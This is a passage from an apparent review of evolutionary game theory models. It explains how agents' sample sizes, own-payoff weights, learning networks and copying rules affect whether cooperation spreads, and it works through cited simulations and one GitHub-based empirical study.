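Comparing individuals can also show agents which groups are successful. In *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (2013), agents usually compare payoffs within their own group, which tends to work against cooperation, and only rarely with a member of another group. Between these rare comparisons, a new strategy has time to die out in its group or take it over. Each comparison across groups is therefore between members of two uniform groups, and the agent with the higher payoff belongs to the more successful one.

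In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025) use "group-level imitation" to mean copying only members of one's own group. This can stabilize cooperation in an optional public goods game without raising its overall level.

Kido and Takezawa (2025), in *Empirical evidence for the spread of cooperation through copying successful groups*, tested the idea with people. In two public goods experiments, they varied whether participants saw information about a cooperative group other than their own. Cooperation spread from one group to another, but the effect faded over time within the receiving groups, and the new cooperation was unlikely to spread further. This fits the models' two steps of copying, in which comparing groups favours contributors but comparing members of the same group favours defectors. The experiments don't establish that comparisons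 within groups caused the decline.

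## Unequal and changing access to information

In the models so far, all agents sample the same number of neighbours and give their own results the same weight. Real people differ in both respects, and published results seem to disagree on whether such differences help cooperation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that unequal sample sizes either make no difference to cooperation or reduce it. Wang (2026) found that they help if well-connected agents see more than others. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, found that unequal access helps, and helps most when well-connected agents see less.

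Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how many others an agent can see with how many others can see and copy that agent. In the 2023 simulations, only the number an agent can see varies. In Zhao and colleagues' model, a link lets two agents see each other, so an agent who sees more agents also gets copied more.

### Unequal samples on a regular network

Wang, Zhou and colleagues simulated 100 agents with five neighbours each and compared three distributions of sample size, all averaging three neighbours. In the equal distribution, every agent sampled three. In the uniform distribution, 20 agents sampled one neighbour, 20 sampled two, and so on up to five. In the bell-shaped distribution, 48 agents sampled three neighbours, 20 sampled two, 20 sampled four, 6 sampled one and 6 sampled five.

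The threshold was the same for all three distributions when agents ignored their own results, but the equal distribution was best for cooperation when they considered them. The same was true in public goods games, as expected, because agents in this population have too few neighbours for the clustering reversal to occur.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm to how the critical ratio levels off as samples grow. For this population with equal weights, the ratio is 15.6 for samples of two, 10.3 for three, 8.6 for four and 7.8 for five. Reducing a sample from three to two therefore hurts cooperation much more than increasing it from three to four helps, so agents with large samples cannot make up for the harm done by agents with small ones.

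They call this explanation approximate, and it can't be taken literally, because pairwise comparison has no positive threshold to average with the others. We can instead average the weight of the two-link contest. A focal individual that samples s neighbours gives that contest a weight proportional to 1 − 1/s, which is 0 for a sample of one, 0.5 for two, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. This weight also rises more slowly as s grows, so varying the sample sizes around the same mean lowers the average weight.

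If all agents have the same own weight and sample sizes are assigned at random, a mixed population behaves on average like one where everyone's sample size is the harmonic mean of the sizes (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). The table gives the resulting critical ratios.

| Distribution | Mean sample | Harmonic mean | θ = 0 | θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 5.44 | 10.3 |
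| Bell-shaped | 3 | 2.62 | 5.44 | 10.7 |
| Uniform | 3 | 2.19 | 5.44 | 11.5 |

The harm is modest, even though a fifth of the agents in the uniform case see only one neighbour. At θ = 0 there is no one-link contest to balance against, so a lower average weight slows selection but does not change the threshold.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks with hubs and reached the same conclusions. They apparently did not match sample sizes to degree. In their tests at θ = 0, described earlier, the threshold was slightly higher on networks with hubs than on regular networks, and slightly lower on small-world networks than on regular ones. With equal weights, larger samples lowered the threshold on both kinds of irregular network, and the small-world networks lost most of their advantage.

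### Giving more information to well-connected agents

Wang let each agent have its own sample size and own weight. The one-link and two-link contests then have different weights on each link of the network. For a cooperator i and its neighbour j, Wang calls these weights *competition rates*:

one-link rate = (1 − θ<sub>i</sub>)(θ<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub>),

two-link rate = (1 − θ<sub>i</sub>)(1 − θ<sub>j</sub>) × d<sub>j</sub>(s<sub>j</sub> − 1)/[s<sub>j</sub>(d<sub>j</sub> − 1)].

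Both agents' own weights appear in the one-link rate because either agent may be the focal individual. In the two-link contest, only j can be the focal individual, so that rate depends on how many neighbours j samples. The factor 1 − θ<sub>i</sub> appears in both rates, so it does not affect their balance. It offsets the extra long-run influence of agents who rarely change their strategy.

Wang looked for the allocation of a fixed total number of observations that gives the two-link contest the largest share of competition, summed over all links. A well-connected agent's sample affects the contests on all its links, so an extra observation is worth more to that agent than to a poorly connected one. But each further observation adds less than the one before. The best sample size therefore rises with degree, but only roughly as its square root, which fits Wang's finding that the best allocations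 follow degree but have a fairly low variance.

On networks with hubs, the best allocation of sample sizes lowered the critical ratio, while the worst raised it and could even make it negative, in which case selection favours spite. When Wang used the same sets of sample sizes on a regular network, equal samples did best, as in the 2023 simulations.

The size of the two-link share can't explain everything Wang found, because at θ = 0 all competition is between agents two links apart, whatever the sample sizes. Yet high variance in sample size still helped cooperation at θ = 0 on networks with hubs if the larger samples went to the better-connected agents. Wang shows the same thing on a network of six agents, where a fairly even allocation that rises with degree was best at θ = 0.5 and a more uneven one was best at θ = 0. Giving the larger samples to poorly connected agents was worst in both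 cases.

A likely reason is that sample sizes also determine how much weight the contests around each focal individual carry relative to those around others. These differences in weight average out on a regular network with randomly assigned samples. On an irregular network, cooperators do better in some places than in others, so giving some contests more weight can change how well cooperation does overall.

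### Hubs that rely on themselves

On regular networks, a higher own weight makes cooperation harder. Wang found that raising the own weight of hubs can instead make it easier. In one example, two stars, each with a hub and four leaves, are joined by a single link between a leaf of each. Wang held the average own weight fixed and shifted weight between hubs and leaves. As the hubs' own weight rose, the critical ratio first increased and then fell.

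The competition rates give the following critical ratios for this network if agents see all their neighbours and the average own weight is 0.2.

| Own weight of hubs | Own weight of leaves | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 3.0 |

Shifting the weight that individuals give their own results to the hubs halves the critical ratio, compared with everyone giving their own result equal weight. The ratio is still slightly above 2.7, its value when nobody considers their own result.

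An agent with a high own weight copies others less often and gives its own payoff more weight when deciding whether to copy. We can separate these effects by letting the agents in the last row copy just as rarely but ignore their own payoffs. The critical ratio is then 1.9. Hubs therefore help cooperation by rarely changing their strategy, but still harm it by considering their own payoffs.

Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, had already studied hubs that update rarely. Agents in their model ignore their own results and see all their neighbours, but some revise their strategies more often than others. Of the four kinds of network they tested, those with hubs had the highest critical ratio when everyone updated equally often, but the lowest when an agent's update rate was inversely proportional to its degree.

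Meng and colleagues explain this with two linked star networks. To take over, cooperation usually has to spread to one hub, then that hub's leaves, then the other hub, and then the remaining agents. A cooperating hub that updates often is likely to copy a defector before its leaves have become cooperators. If it updates rarely, its leaves have time to copy it, and their help then raises its payoff. A defecting hub lowers its own payoff when its leaves copy it.

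The benefit comes from hubs updating more slowly than the agents around them, not from slow updating as such.

Wang also studied growing networks in which newcomers joined one at a time and could choose whom to link to based on an agent's own weight or access to information. Cooperation did better when newcomers preferred agents with a high own weight than when they chose at random, and worse when they preferred agents with a low own weight. A mild preference for agents with good access to information also helped cooperation, but a strong one harmed it.

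### Cooperators who hold to their strategy

Own weight could also depend on strategy. For example, cooperators might stick to their behaviour out of conscience. Wang found that under weak selection, cooperators are favoured if and only if their own weight, θ<sub>C</sub>, is greater than that of defectors, θ<sub>D</sub>, and the benefit-to-cost ratio hardly matters.

On a regular network, each link between a cooperator and a defector gives both of them a chance to convert the other. If payoffs have no effect, a cooperator who gets to revise its strategy switches with probability (1 − θ<sub>C</sub>) times the share of defectors among its neighbours, and a defector switches with probability (1 − θ<sub>D</sub>) times the share of cooperators among its neighbours. So at every stage, the number of cooperators is (1 − θ<sub>D</sub>)/(1 − θ<sub>C</sub>) times as likely to rise as to fall.

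Small differences in own weight add up over many updates. With 100 agents, θ<sub>C</sub> = 0.51 and θ<sub>D</sub> = 0.5, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 2.3% and a lone defector with probability 0.3%, compared with 1% for each when the own weights are equal. These effects are much larger than the payoff effects in the earlier examples.

Wang takes the result as support for the importance of morality in sustaining cooperation, but the argument does not depend on cooperators helping anyone. Any behaviour would spread in this way if people who adopted it became harder to convert, and defection does so when θ<sub>D</sub> is higher. The effect favours cooperation in practice only if cooperators really are harder to convert than defectors, which the model assumes.

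Sample sizes that depend on strategy have no such effect. When cooperators and defectors have the same own weight, swapping their sample sizes leaves the critical ratio unchanged. If that weight is above 0, a larger sample for either strategy lowers the ratio.

### Evidence from GitHub

Wang looked for the predicted pattern among software developers on GitHub, a platform where people store code in repositories and propose changes to one another's code through *pull requests*. Wang counted contributions to other people's repositories as cooperation because they take time and benefit others.

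The study covers 464,853 developers and nearly two million links between them, based on who collaborated over seven days. Wang measured their behaviour the following day, 12 February 2025. The hubs are the 23,243 developers in the top 5% by number of links.

A hub's sample size, s, is the number of its collaborators whose work it visibly looked at that day, by starring a repository or reviewing a pull request. Its own weight, θ, is the average of two measures from the preceding week: how consistently it behaved across repositories with different owners, and how often it rejected pull requests from outsiders to projects it maintained. The outcome is the average cooperation rate among the hub's collaborators.

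| | Hub looked at no collaborator's work | Hub looked at some |
|---|---|---|
| Low own weight | 0.327 | 0.444 |
| High own weight | 0.375 | 0.544 |

Cooperation was highest around hubs that had looked at others' work and scored high on own weight. Cooperation first fell and then rose as the hubs' own weight increased, similar to the pattern in the two-star example.

The strictest regressions compared hubs within the same owner's projects and adjusted for their number of links and recent activity. A higher own weight was still associated with more cooperation. The estimate for sample size was imprecise, even when Wang measured behaviour over three days, which gave hubs more time to look at others' work. The evidence that hubs' access to social information matters is therefore weak.

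The difference between the columns also has a simpler possible explanation. A hub can review a collaborator's pull request only if the collaborator has submitted one, often to somebody else's repository, and that kind of work counts as cooperation. The two measures could therefore rise together even if nobody is copying.

The measure of own weight is also a poor proxy for θ in the model. Developers may reject outsiders' code because they have high standards or a busy project, so rejection doesn't show how they weigh their own success against that of others. The study measured neither payoffs nor copying, so the correlation it found is consistent with the model but doesn't test the model's mechanism.

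### Playing with some people and learning from others

In the models so far, agents learn only from the partners they play with. But they may see only some of their partners, or also learn from agents they don't play with. *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) therefore uses two networks. The *interaction network* determines who plays with whom, and the *learning network* (the paper's "replacement graph") determines who can copy whom.

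Suppose each agent has h game partners and g role models, and l people are both. Under the death-birth rule in a large population, selection favours cooperators if

b/c > hg/l.

If each agent has eight partners and the same eight agents are its role models, the critical ratio is 8. If only four of them are both partners and role models, it is 16. If none are both, no ratio is high enough for cooperation to spread. Cooperation spreads when an agent copies a cooperator and then helps it, because the help raises the cooperator's payoff and makes others more likely to copy it too. An agent that copies a cooperator but doesn't play with it can't give this help.

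Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations of populations of 100 and 500 agreed well with the formula, apart from a shift that shrank as the population grew. They concluded that any mismatch between the two networks makes cooperation harder. Yet if agents learn from only some of their partners, g equals l and the critical ratio is h, the same as when they learn from all of them. As with random samples at θ = 0, reducing everyone's information equally makes no difference.

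The number of partners agents see does matter if they also consider their own results. For the imitation rule, *Evolutionary graph theory* (Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) gives a critical ratio of h(g + 2)/l. With eight partners, this ratio is 10 if agents see all of them and 12 if they see only four.

These formulas also show how much it matters whether agents always see the same partners or draw a new sample at every update. The table gives critical ratios for large populations in which each agent has eight partners and gives equal weight to itself and everyone it sees.

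| Partners seen | Always the same ones | New sample at each update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When all agents see the same number of partners, fixed links are slightly better for cooperation than changing ones, but they make no difference if agents ignore their own results. With either kind of link, agents cooperate less when they see fewer partners.

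### Learning networks that change over time

Zhao and colleagues kept the interaction network fixed and let the learning network change. In their main model, agents apply the death-birth rule to whichever partners they can currently see. After a set number of updates, the visible links change.

They built three such populations from records of who was near whom in an office building, a high school and a village in Malawi. The interaction network contains all the contacts in a record. The learning network at a given time contains only the contacts within one time window, whose length ranged from 2 to 24 hours for the office, 4 to 24 for the school and 24 to 96 for the village.

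In all three populations, the critical ratio was lower with changing links than when agents could always see all their partners. Shorter windows, which contain fewer links, lowered it further. The pattern remained when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the contact times or activated links at random, so it doesn't depend on when people actually met. The contact records make the networks realistic, but the cooperation and copying are simulated.

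The gain appears to come from unequal access to information, since seeing fewer partners doesn't lower the critical ratio by itself. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a lattice where each agent has eight partners. The critical ratio was 20.44 whether every agent could see all eight partners, exactly six, or exactly four. (It is far above 8 because the population is small; the death-birth formula gives 20.44 for 25 agents.) When some agents could see more partners than others, with the average held at six or four, the ratio fell, and it fell further as access became more unequal.

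Sparse networks are usually also unequal. Suppose each agent has eight partners and a random quarter of all links are visible. Agents then see two partners on average, but about 10% see none and 11% see four or more. If three quarters of the links are visible, agents see six partners on average, and the number varies much less relative to that average.

The learning networks in the lattice test did not change over time, so something else lowered the threshold there. Change helps when a sparse, unequal network splits into separate pieces, as it often does, because cooperation can't spread between pieces without new links. In the simulations, the number of cooperators stalled when the links stayed fixed but jumped when new links joined the pieces.

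### Why being seen matters

Allen and colleagues extended their random-walk method to any pair of interaction and learning networks. Random walks along learning links trace strategies back to their sources, and a final step along an interaction link shows whose help an agent receives. Zhao and colleagues later derived an exact threshold of this kind and simplified it for large populations, where the critical ratio is approximately 1/R. R, the *reciprocity intensity*, measures how much an agent benefits from the help of those who copy it.

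If everyone has d game partners and learns only from them, their expression for R simplifies further, and the critical ratio becomes

(b/c)\* ≈ 2d/(1 + F).

We find F by averaging the number of visible partners over each agent's role models, averaging the result over all agents, and dividing by the average number of visible partners in the population. When all agents have equal access, F = 1 and the critical ratio is d. Unequal access raises F above 1 for the same reason that people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. Well-connected people appear in many others' lists of friends.

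In one example, each agent has six game partners. A quarter of the agents see all six, and the rest see only two, both from the well-informed quarter. Agents therefore see three partners on average. The role models of well-informed agents see two partners each, and the role models of the others see six, so role models see (2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5 partners on average and F = 5/3. The critical ratio falls from 6 to 4.5.

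If agents kept the same sample sizes but drew new samples at each update, a quarter would sample all six partners and the rest would sample two at random. Each agent would then copy all its partners equally often in the long run, and the critical ratio at θ = 0 would stay at 6. With fixed links, by contrast, other agents can copy only the well-informed ones. A well-informed cooperator can convert all six of its partners to cooperation, since they have few others to learn from, and all six then help it.

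This largely reconciles Zhao and colleagues' results with the 2023 simulations, where unequal samples didn't make some agents more visible than others. It also fits their results for links that stayed visible for different lengths of time. When links changed every ten updates, the threshold was close to that for full information or only somewhat lower, and it fell further the longer links lasted. Drawing a new sample at every update is the fastest possible change.

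Whether agents consider their own results doesn't explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues also tested the imitation rule, under which agents do consider them, and changing links again lowered the threshold. Under this rule, seeing fewer partners harms cooperation by giving an agent's own result more weight, but the inequality that comes with sparse links helps cooperation. In their simulations, the benefit outweighed the harm.

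Inequality stops helping cooperation if agents also have unequal numbers of game partners. When agents play with exactly the people they can see, R is one divided by the average degree, however unequal the degrees are. A widely copied agent then also has many game partners, so each partner's help adds little to its average payoff. Zhao and colleagues found that the threshold rose with inequality here, which agrees with the earlier finding that networks with hubs have a higher threshold than regular ones.

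### Should hubs see more or less?

Zhao and colleagues wrote an algorithm that allocates the extra access on irregular interaction networks. It chooses which links are visible and can favour some agents over others. They tested it on two artificial networks and on the office and village networks. In all four, the threshold was lowest when agents with few game partners got the most visible links, and highest when hubs got the most. Choosing at random gave thresholds in between.

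Wang advises giving hubs more information. Both models average payoffs over an agent's games, so the payoff calculation can't explain the contradiction. Own weight can't explain it either, because hubs did best with larger samples even at θ = 0. The difference again seems to be visibility. In Wang's model, a hub with a larger sample compares more of its neighbours before copying one, but its neighbours are no more likely to copy it. In Zhao and colleagues' model, giving a hub more visible links also gives it more followers.

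When payoffs are averaged over partners, a hub gains less from each follower than an agent with few partners does. If one of an agent's two game partners starts to cooperate, the agent's average payoff rises by b/2. For a hub with 20 partners, the rise is only b/20. Cooperation therefore does better when the widely copied agents have few partners. This might not hold if payoffs were summed, because each new cooperator would then add b to either agent's payoff.

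The order in which links become visible also affects the threshold. Zhao and colleagues generated ten sparse, unequal learning networks for each population and showed them to the agents in different orders. The threshold was lowest when the networks with the highest reciprocity intensity came first, and in the best cases it was nearly half the value for full information. The simulations start with a single cooperator, so showing a network that favours cooperation early helps cooperators while they are few and most likely to die out.

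## Copying the best performer when payoffs matter strongly

The thresholds in the earlier sections hold when payoffs barely affect whom an agent copies. In Nowak and May's 1992 model, by contrast, each agent compares itself with all its neighbours and copies whoever earned the most. In such a model, letting agents see more of their neighbours still helps cooperators, at least where a block of cooperators meets a block of defectors. Letting them see agents beyond their game partners can help or hurt cooperators, depending on the game, the network and how agents choose among those they see.

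### One boundary by hand

Nowak and May placed agents on a square grid with eight neighbours each, and all agents revised their strategies at the same time. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned between 1 and 2 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were about 0. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) repeated the simulations and confirmed that many cooperators survived on the grid, although none would in a well-mixed population.

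The donation game is harsher on cooperators, because they lose c to every defector they meet. Suppose a straight line separates cooperators from defectors on the grid. The table gives each agent's total payoff from its eight games, with c = 1.

| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | b = 5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator behind the boundary | 8 | 8b − 8c | 32 | 16 |
| Cooperator at the boundary | 5 | 5b − 8c | 17 | 7 |
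| Defector at the boundary | 3 | 3b | 15 | 9 |
| Defector behind the boundary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At b = 5, the best performer a boundary defector can see is a cooperator earning 17, so it switches, and the cooperators advance by one row. At b = 3, a boundary defector earns more than the cooperators next to it, so it keeps defecting. The boundary cooperators earn less than the defectors opposite, but each also sees a cooperator behind it earning 16, so they keep cooperating and the boundary doesn't move. In general, cooperators advance if b/c is above 4, stay in place between 1.6 and 4, and retreat below 1.6.

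The value of 4 is half the death-birth threshold for eight neighbours. That threshold reflects an average advantage of one cooperating neighbour, whereas a cooperator at a straight boundary has two more cooperating neighbours than the defector next to it. The condition is therefore 2b > dc, or b/c > d/2, which also applies on grids of degree 4 and 6.

Whether cooperators spread depends on the shape of their cluster. A lone cooperator earns −8 and disappears at once. But Roca and colleagues found that a two-by-three block of cooperators grows under the same condition that lets cooperators advance along a straight boundary with defectors. At b = 5, the block's two middle members earn 17, more than any defector around them, so the defectors beside them switch to cooperation.

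*Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) points out that agents in Nowak and May's original simulations also played against themselves. In the donation game, this would add b − c to each cooperator's payoff and lower the value needed for an advance from 4 to 3. The 2008 study found much less cooperation when agents using other copying rules were also present.

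### Seeing only part of the neighbourhood

Each agent now samples s of its eight neighbours and copies the best performer among them, unless its own payoff is at least as high. The table shows how a single update affects an agent at the straight boundary.

| Sample size s | b/c above 4: defector turns cooperator | b/c from 1.6 to 4: cooperator turns defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 32.1% |
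| 3 | 82.1% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

Above 4, a larger sample only speeds up the cooperators' advance, because boundary cooperators earn more than the defectors opposite and never switch. Between 1.6 and 4, sample size determines whether cooperators keep their territory. A boundary cooperator switches if its sample includes a defector but none of the three successful cooperators behind it, which cannot happen if it samples at least six neighbours.

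Larger samples therefore help cooperators here, as they do under weak selection, but for a different reason. They let an agent at the edge of a cluster see how well the agents inside it are doing. The calculation covers only the first update, because random samples soon make a straight boundary ragged.

### Altruists on a ring

The economists Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked developed an exact theory of a related rule in *Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (1998), using a model of agents on a ring from their 1996 working paper. An altruist gives 1 to each of its two neighbours at a total cost of C, and an egoist gives nothing. Each agent adopts whichever strategy has the higher average payoff among itself and its two neighbours.

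Take a long string of altruists next to a long string of egoists. The egoist at the boundary earns 1 and the egoist behind it earns 0, an average of 1/2. The altruist at the boundary earns 1 − C. The egoist therefore switches if

C < 1/2,

which corresponds to b/c > 4 in the donation game. The boundary altruist keeps its strategy under the same condition.

This result depends on averaging. The boundary egoist earns more than the altruist next to it at any positive cost, so it would never switch if it copied the best individual it could see. It switches because the other egoist's low payoff pulls down the average for egoists.

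When C is below 1/2, the population ends up as all egoists, all altruists, or a mix in which strings of at least three altruists are separated by short strings of egoists. In the mixed patterns, at least 60% of agents are altruists. Egoists can't form long strings because those in the middle get no help, which lowers the average payoff of egoists.

Eshel and colleagues then let agents occasionally switch strategy at random. In a large population this favours altruists, even though a single egoist can invade a population of altruists and a single altruist among egoists disappears. Three adjacent altruists are enough to start a takeover in a population of egoists, but removing all the altruists requires many simultaneous switches around the ring. As random switching becomes rarer, the population spends almost all its time in patterns with at least 60% altruists. If C is above 1/2, it instead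 spends almost all its time with no altruists.

A ring is far less favourable to cooperation when agents compare themselves with only one neighbour. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) studies agents who pick one neighbour at random and copy it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. In its model, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The paper proves that a large ring almost certainly ends up with no cooperators if T > S + 1. Every donation game meets this condition. Where a group of cooperators borders a group of defectors, the two agents at the boundary each have one cooperating neighbour, so the defector always earns 2c more, where c is what a cooperator gives up to help one neighbour.

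### Observing further than one plays

Eshel and colleagues don't analyse the case where agents learn from people they don't interact with, but they warn that an altruist inside a string could then become an egoist and split it.

Their rule is simple enough to work out what would happen. Let agents still help only their immediate neighbours, but observe L agents on each side. At a boundary between two long strings, the altruists advance by L places per period if

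C < 1 − 1/(2L).

The limit on C rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when agents observe two others on each side instead of one, and it approaches 1 as L grows. In the donation game, the required b/c falls from 4 to 2.67 and then towards 2. With the wider view, egoists at the boundary see more well-off altruists and more egoists who get no help.

The warning is also correct. With L = 2 and C just above 3/4, the altruist one place behind the boundary sees only the egoist at the boundary, who is doing well. The altruist switches to egoism, which splits the string of altruists, and after two periods the altruists have lost four places. Even when C is below 3/4, a lone egoist among altruists converts two agents on each side instead of one, though they switch back in the next period.

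When agents observe more widely, altruists also need larger initial clusters to survive. If everyone could see the whole of a large ring on which altruists and egoists were mixed at random, both types would have about the same number of altruistic neighbours. Egoists would therefore earn about C more on average, and everyone would become an egoist in the first period.

In their main extension, Eshel and colleagues had each agent interact with and observe two neighbours on each side, with altruists giving 1 to each of the four. Altruists survived rare random switching when C was between 5/6 and 1, but egoists eventually took over when C was between 3/4 and 5/6. When altruists give up less, shorter strings of them can survive, which allows egoists to sit closer together, until a precisely placed series of single switches can remove the remaining altruists. They treat this result with caution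 because such a series becomes very unlikely in a large population.

The distances over which agents play and learn also matter in *The emergence of kinship behavior in structured populations of unrelated individuals* (Shaked, Eshel and Sansone, 1999). There, a strategy can resist every small group of invaders only if agents act as if they were related to their neighbours, and how closely related they must act depends on those distances.

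### Simulations that widen the learning neighbourhood

Wu and Wang (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, simulated the donation game on a grid of 200 by 200 agents. Each agent played with its four nearest neighbours and added up the payoffs. It could learn from the same four, from the 12, 24 or 40 agents within two, three or four steps, or from the whole population. To revise its strategy, it picked one of these agents at random and applied the pairwise-comparison rule. The selection intensity was 10, with payoffs scaled so that two cooperators earn 1 each.

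Cooperation was highest when agents could learn from others within two steps, whether agents revised one at a time or all at once. When they revised one at a time, wider ranges helped only over a small interval of benefits, and cooperators died out when agents could learn from the whole population. When they all revised at once, every wider range produced more cooperation than the narrowest.

Wu and Wang conclude that both too little and too much information favour defection. But their agents always compared themselves with just one other agent. Wu and Wang varied where that other agent might be, not how many agents each one saw.

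The benefits were also very high. In a version where some agents could learn from many more others than the rest could, cooperators dominated when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was about 84, and defectors dominated when it was about 37. Cooperation in this version again peaked at an intermediate amount of access.

The improvement requires strong selection. Under weak selection, the random-walk method from the section on rivals one and two links away also applies to this grid. Someone who helps a cooperator's rival is one learning step further from the cooperator than someone who helps the cooperator itself, and that step accounts for one update of the time before the two walks meet. The comparison is therefore −c(N − 1) − b at every learning range, as in ordinary pairwise comparison, so no benefit is high enough to favor cooperation.

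Wu and Wang do not establish the mechanism. The boundary calculations suggest that looking two steps away may help because it lets a defector next to a cluster of cooperators see the successful ones inside, while looking much further also lets cooperators deep in the cluster see successful defectors outside it.

The best range was different in the simulations in Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli's *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, where agents chose how much to invest in helping others. An investment of I lowered the agent's payoff by 0.7I and raised each partner's by 8(1 − e<sup>−I</sup>). On a 70 by 70 grid, agents copied the investment of the most successful agent in their learning neighbourhood, with small random changes.

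When agents played with and learned from the same eight neighbours, the average investment settled at about 1.05. The level that would maximise everyone's payoff is about 2.4. Widening both neighbourhoods together made little difference up to a radius of 2, but investment fell to 0.6 at a radius of 4 and almost to zero at 5. When the two radii differed by more than about 0.5, cooperation collapsed, whichever was larger. (A fractional radius means that agents include those in the outermost ring only some of the time.)

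Inaba and Akiyama (2022), in *Effect of expanding learning scope on the evolution of cooperation*, found that the best range for choosing whom to copy depended on the benefit of cooperation. They simulated public goods games in groups of four on networks with hubs, each with 1,000 agents who had four neighbours on average. Each agent looked at three others, chosen at random from everyone within a given number of links, and copied the highest earner of the three if it had earned more than the agent itself. The table shows the share of cooperators after 800 to 1,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs.

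| Learning range | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 0.9% | 88.6% |
| Two links | not stated | 28.8% |
| Five links, nearly everyone | 16.8% | 58.8% |

At r = 3, cooperators form clusters around hubs when agents learn only from nearby agents. Learning from agents two links away breaks up these clusters. At r = 2, few such clusters survive anyway, and learning from farther away lets agents stuck around a defecting hub copy a successful cooperator elsewhere. The 0.9% is close to what random switching alone would produce, because 1% of agents chose a random strategy in each round.

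The best learning range was intermediate in Wu and Wang's simulations, equal to the playing range in those of Ifti and colleagues, and either the narrowest or the widest in those of Inaba and Akiyama. The studies differ in game, network and copying rule, so they don't show which difference matters most. None tests the effect of sample size, s, because none varies the number of agents seen while keeping the pool fixed.

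### Comparing copying rules across games

Roca and colleagues come closer to such a test. They compared copying rules on grids and random networks of 10,000 agents with four, six or eight neighbours. Half the agents cooperated at the start. Each player received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, which covers prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and *stag hunts*. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, but risky because the other player might defect.

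Two of their rules differ mainly in how many neighbours the focal individual sees. Under the *replicator rule*, the individual picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Under the *multiple replicator rule*, the individual checks all its neighbours in this way, which also makes it more likely to switch. The two rules produced nearly the same results.

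How agents used information mattered more than how much they had. Copying the best performer was the only rule that substantially increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, mainly on grids of degree 6 and 8, which contain triangles. The network had little effect under a rule close to the imitation rule, where agents also see all their neighbours but choose among them in proportion to payoff.

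Clustering affects the results when agents copy the best performer and payoffs matter strongly, although it does not affect the donation game's threshold under weak selection. The square grid with four neighbours has no triangles, and it gave results similar to those of a random network. Copying the best keeps the boundaries between cooperators and defectors straight as they move. Rules with an element of chance make these boundaries irregular, so the calculation for a straight boundary no longer predicts the outcome under those rules.

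The copying rule also helps explain an apparent contradiction. Nowak and May found that a grid helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but Hauert and Doebeli later found that it often harms cooperation in the snowdrift game. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) traces much of the difference to the copying rules, since Nowak and May's agents copied the best performer and Hauert and Doebeli's used the replicator rule. When both games used the same rule, the effect of the grid varied similarly in both.

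Copying the best performer can produce different levels of cooperation on networks with similar clustering. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, simulated this rule on a university's email network and a network of people who vouched for one another's encryption keys. Average clustering was about 0.25 in both. As the temptation to defect rose from 1 towards 2, cooperation fell from nearly 100% to about 15% in the email network, but changed by at most about 10% in the encryption-key network. Lozano and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' communities, which in the encryption-key network had strong local hubs and few links to one another.

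### Takeover thresholds and long-run shares

The simulation results in this section are mostly shares of cooperators after a long time, while those in earlier sections are mostly thresholds for takeover. Under weak selection the two are closely related because, as Wang, Li and Szolnoki note, the fixation probability equals the average final share of cooperators over many runs.

This link can fail when payoffs matter strongly, because neither strategy may take over and the outcome may depend on the initial number of cooperators. A takeover test starts with one cooperator, while simulations of the long-run share often start with cooperators as half the population.

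On a large grid with eight neighbours, b = 9 and c = 1, these two measures rank copying the best and the death-birth rule in opposite orders. If agents copy the best performer, a lone cooperator always disappears, so its fixation probability is zero. A lone defector can't take over either, because the eight neighbours it converts all switch back in the next round, and the cycle repeats. Under the death-birth rule with weak selection, a lone cooperator has slightly more than a 1/N chance of taking over, because b/c is above 8. By the takeover test, the death-birth rule is better for cooperation.

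If half the agents cooperate at the start and are placed at random, small blocks of cooperators are almost certain to survive somewhere on the grid. When agents copy the best performer, these blocks spread across nearly all of it. From this start, copying the best leads to far more cooperation than the death-birth rule with weak selection, under which the final share of cooperators averages only slightly more than half.

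Averaging over many games can also hide the threshold above which a rule favours cooperators. Roca and colleagues averaged the share of cooperators over all the prisoner's dilemmas they simulated. The donation games among them have S = −x and T = 1 + x, where x = c/(b − c) runs from 0 to 1. With eight neighbours, a rule that favours cooperators when b/c exceeds 8 favours them only when x is below 1/7. The rule would therefore seem to have little effect in an average over the whole range, even though it has the lowest threshold of the three older rules under weak selection.

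## How an individual should learn from a small sample

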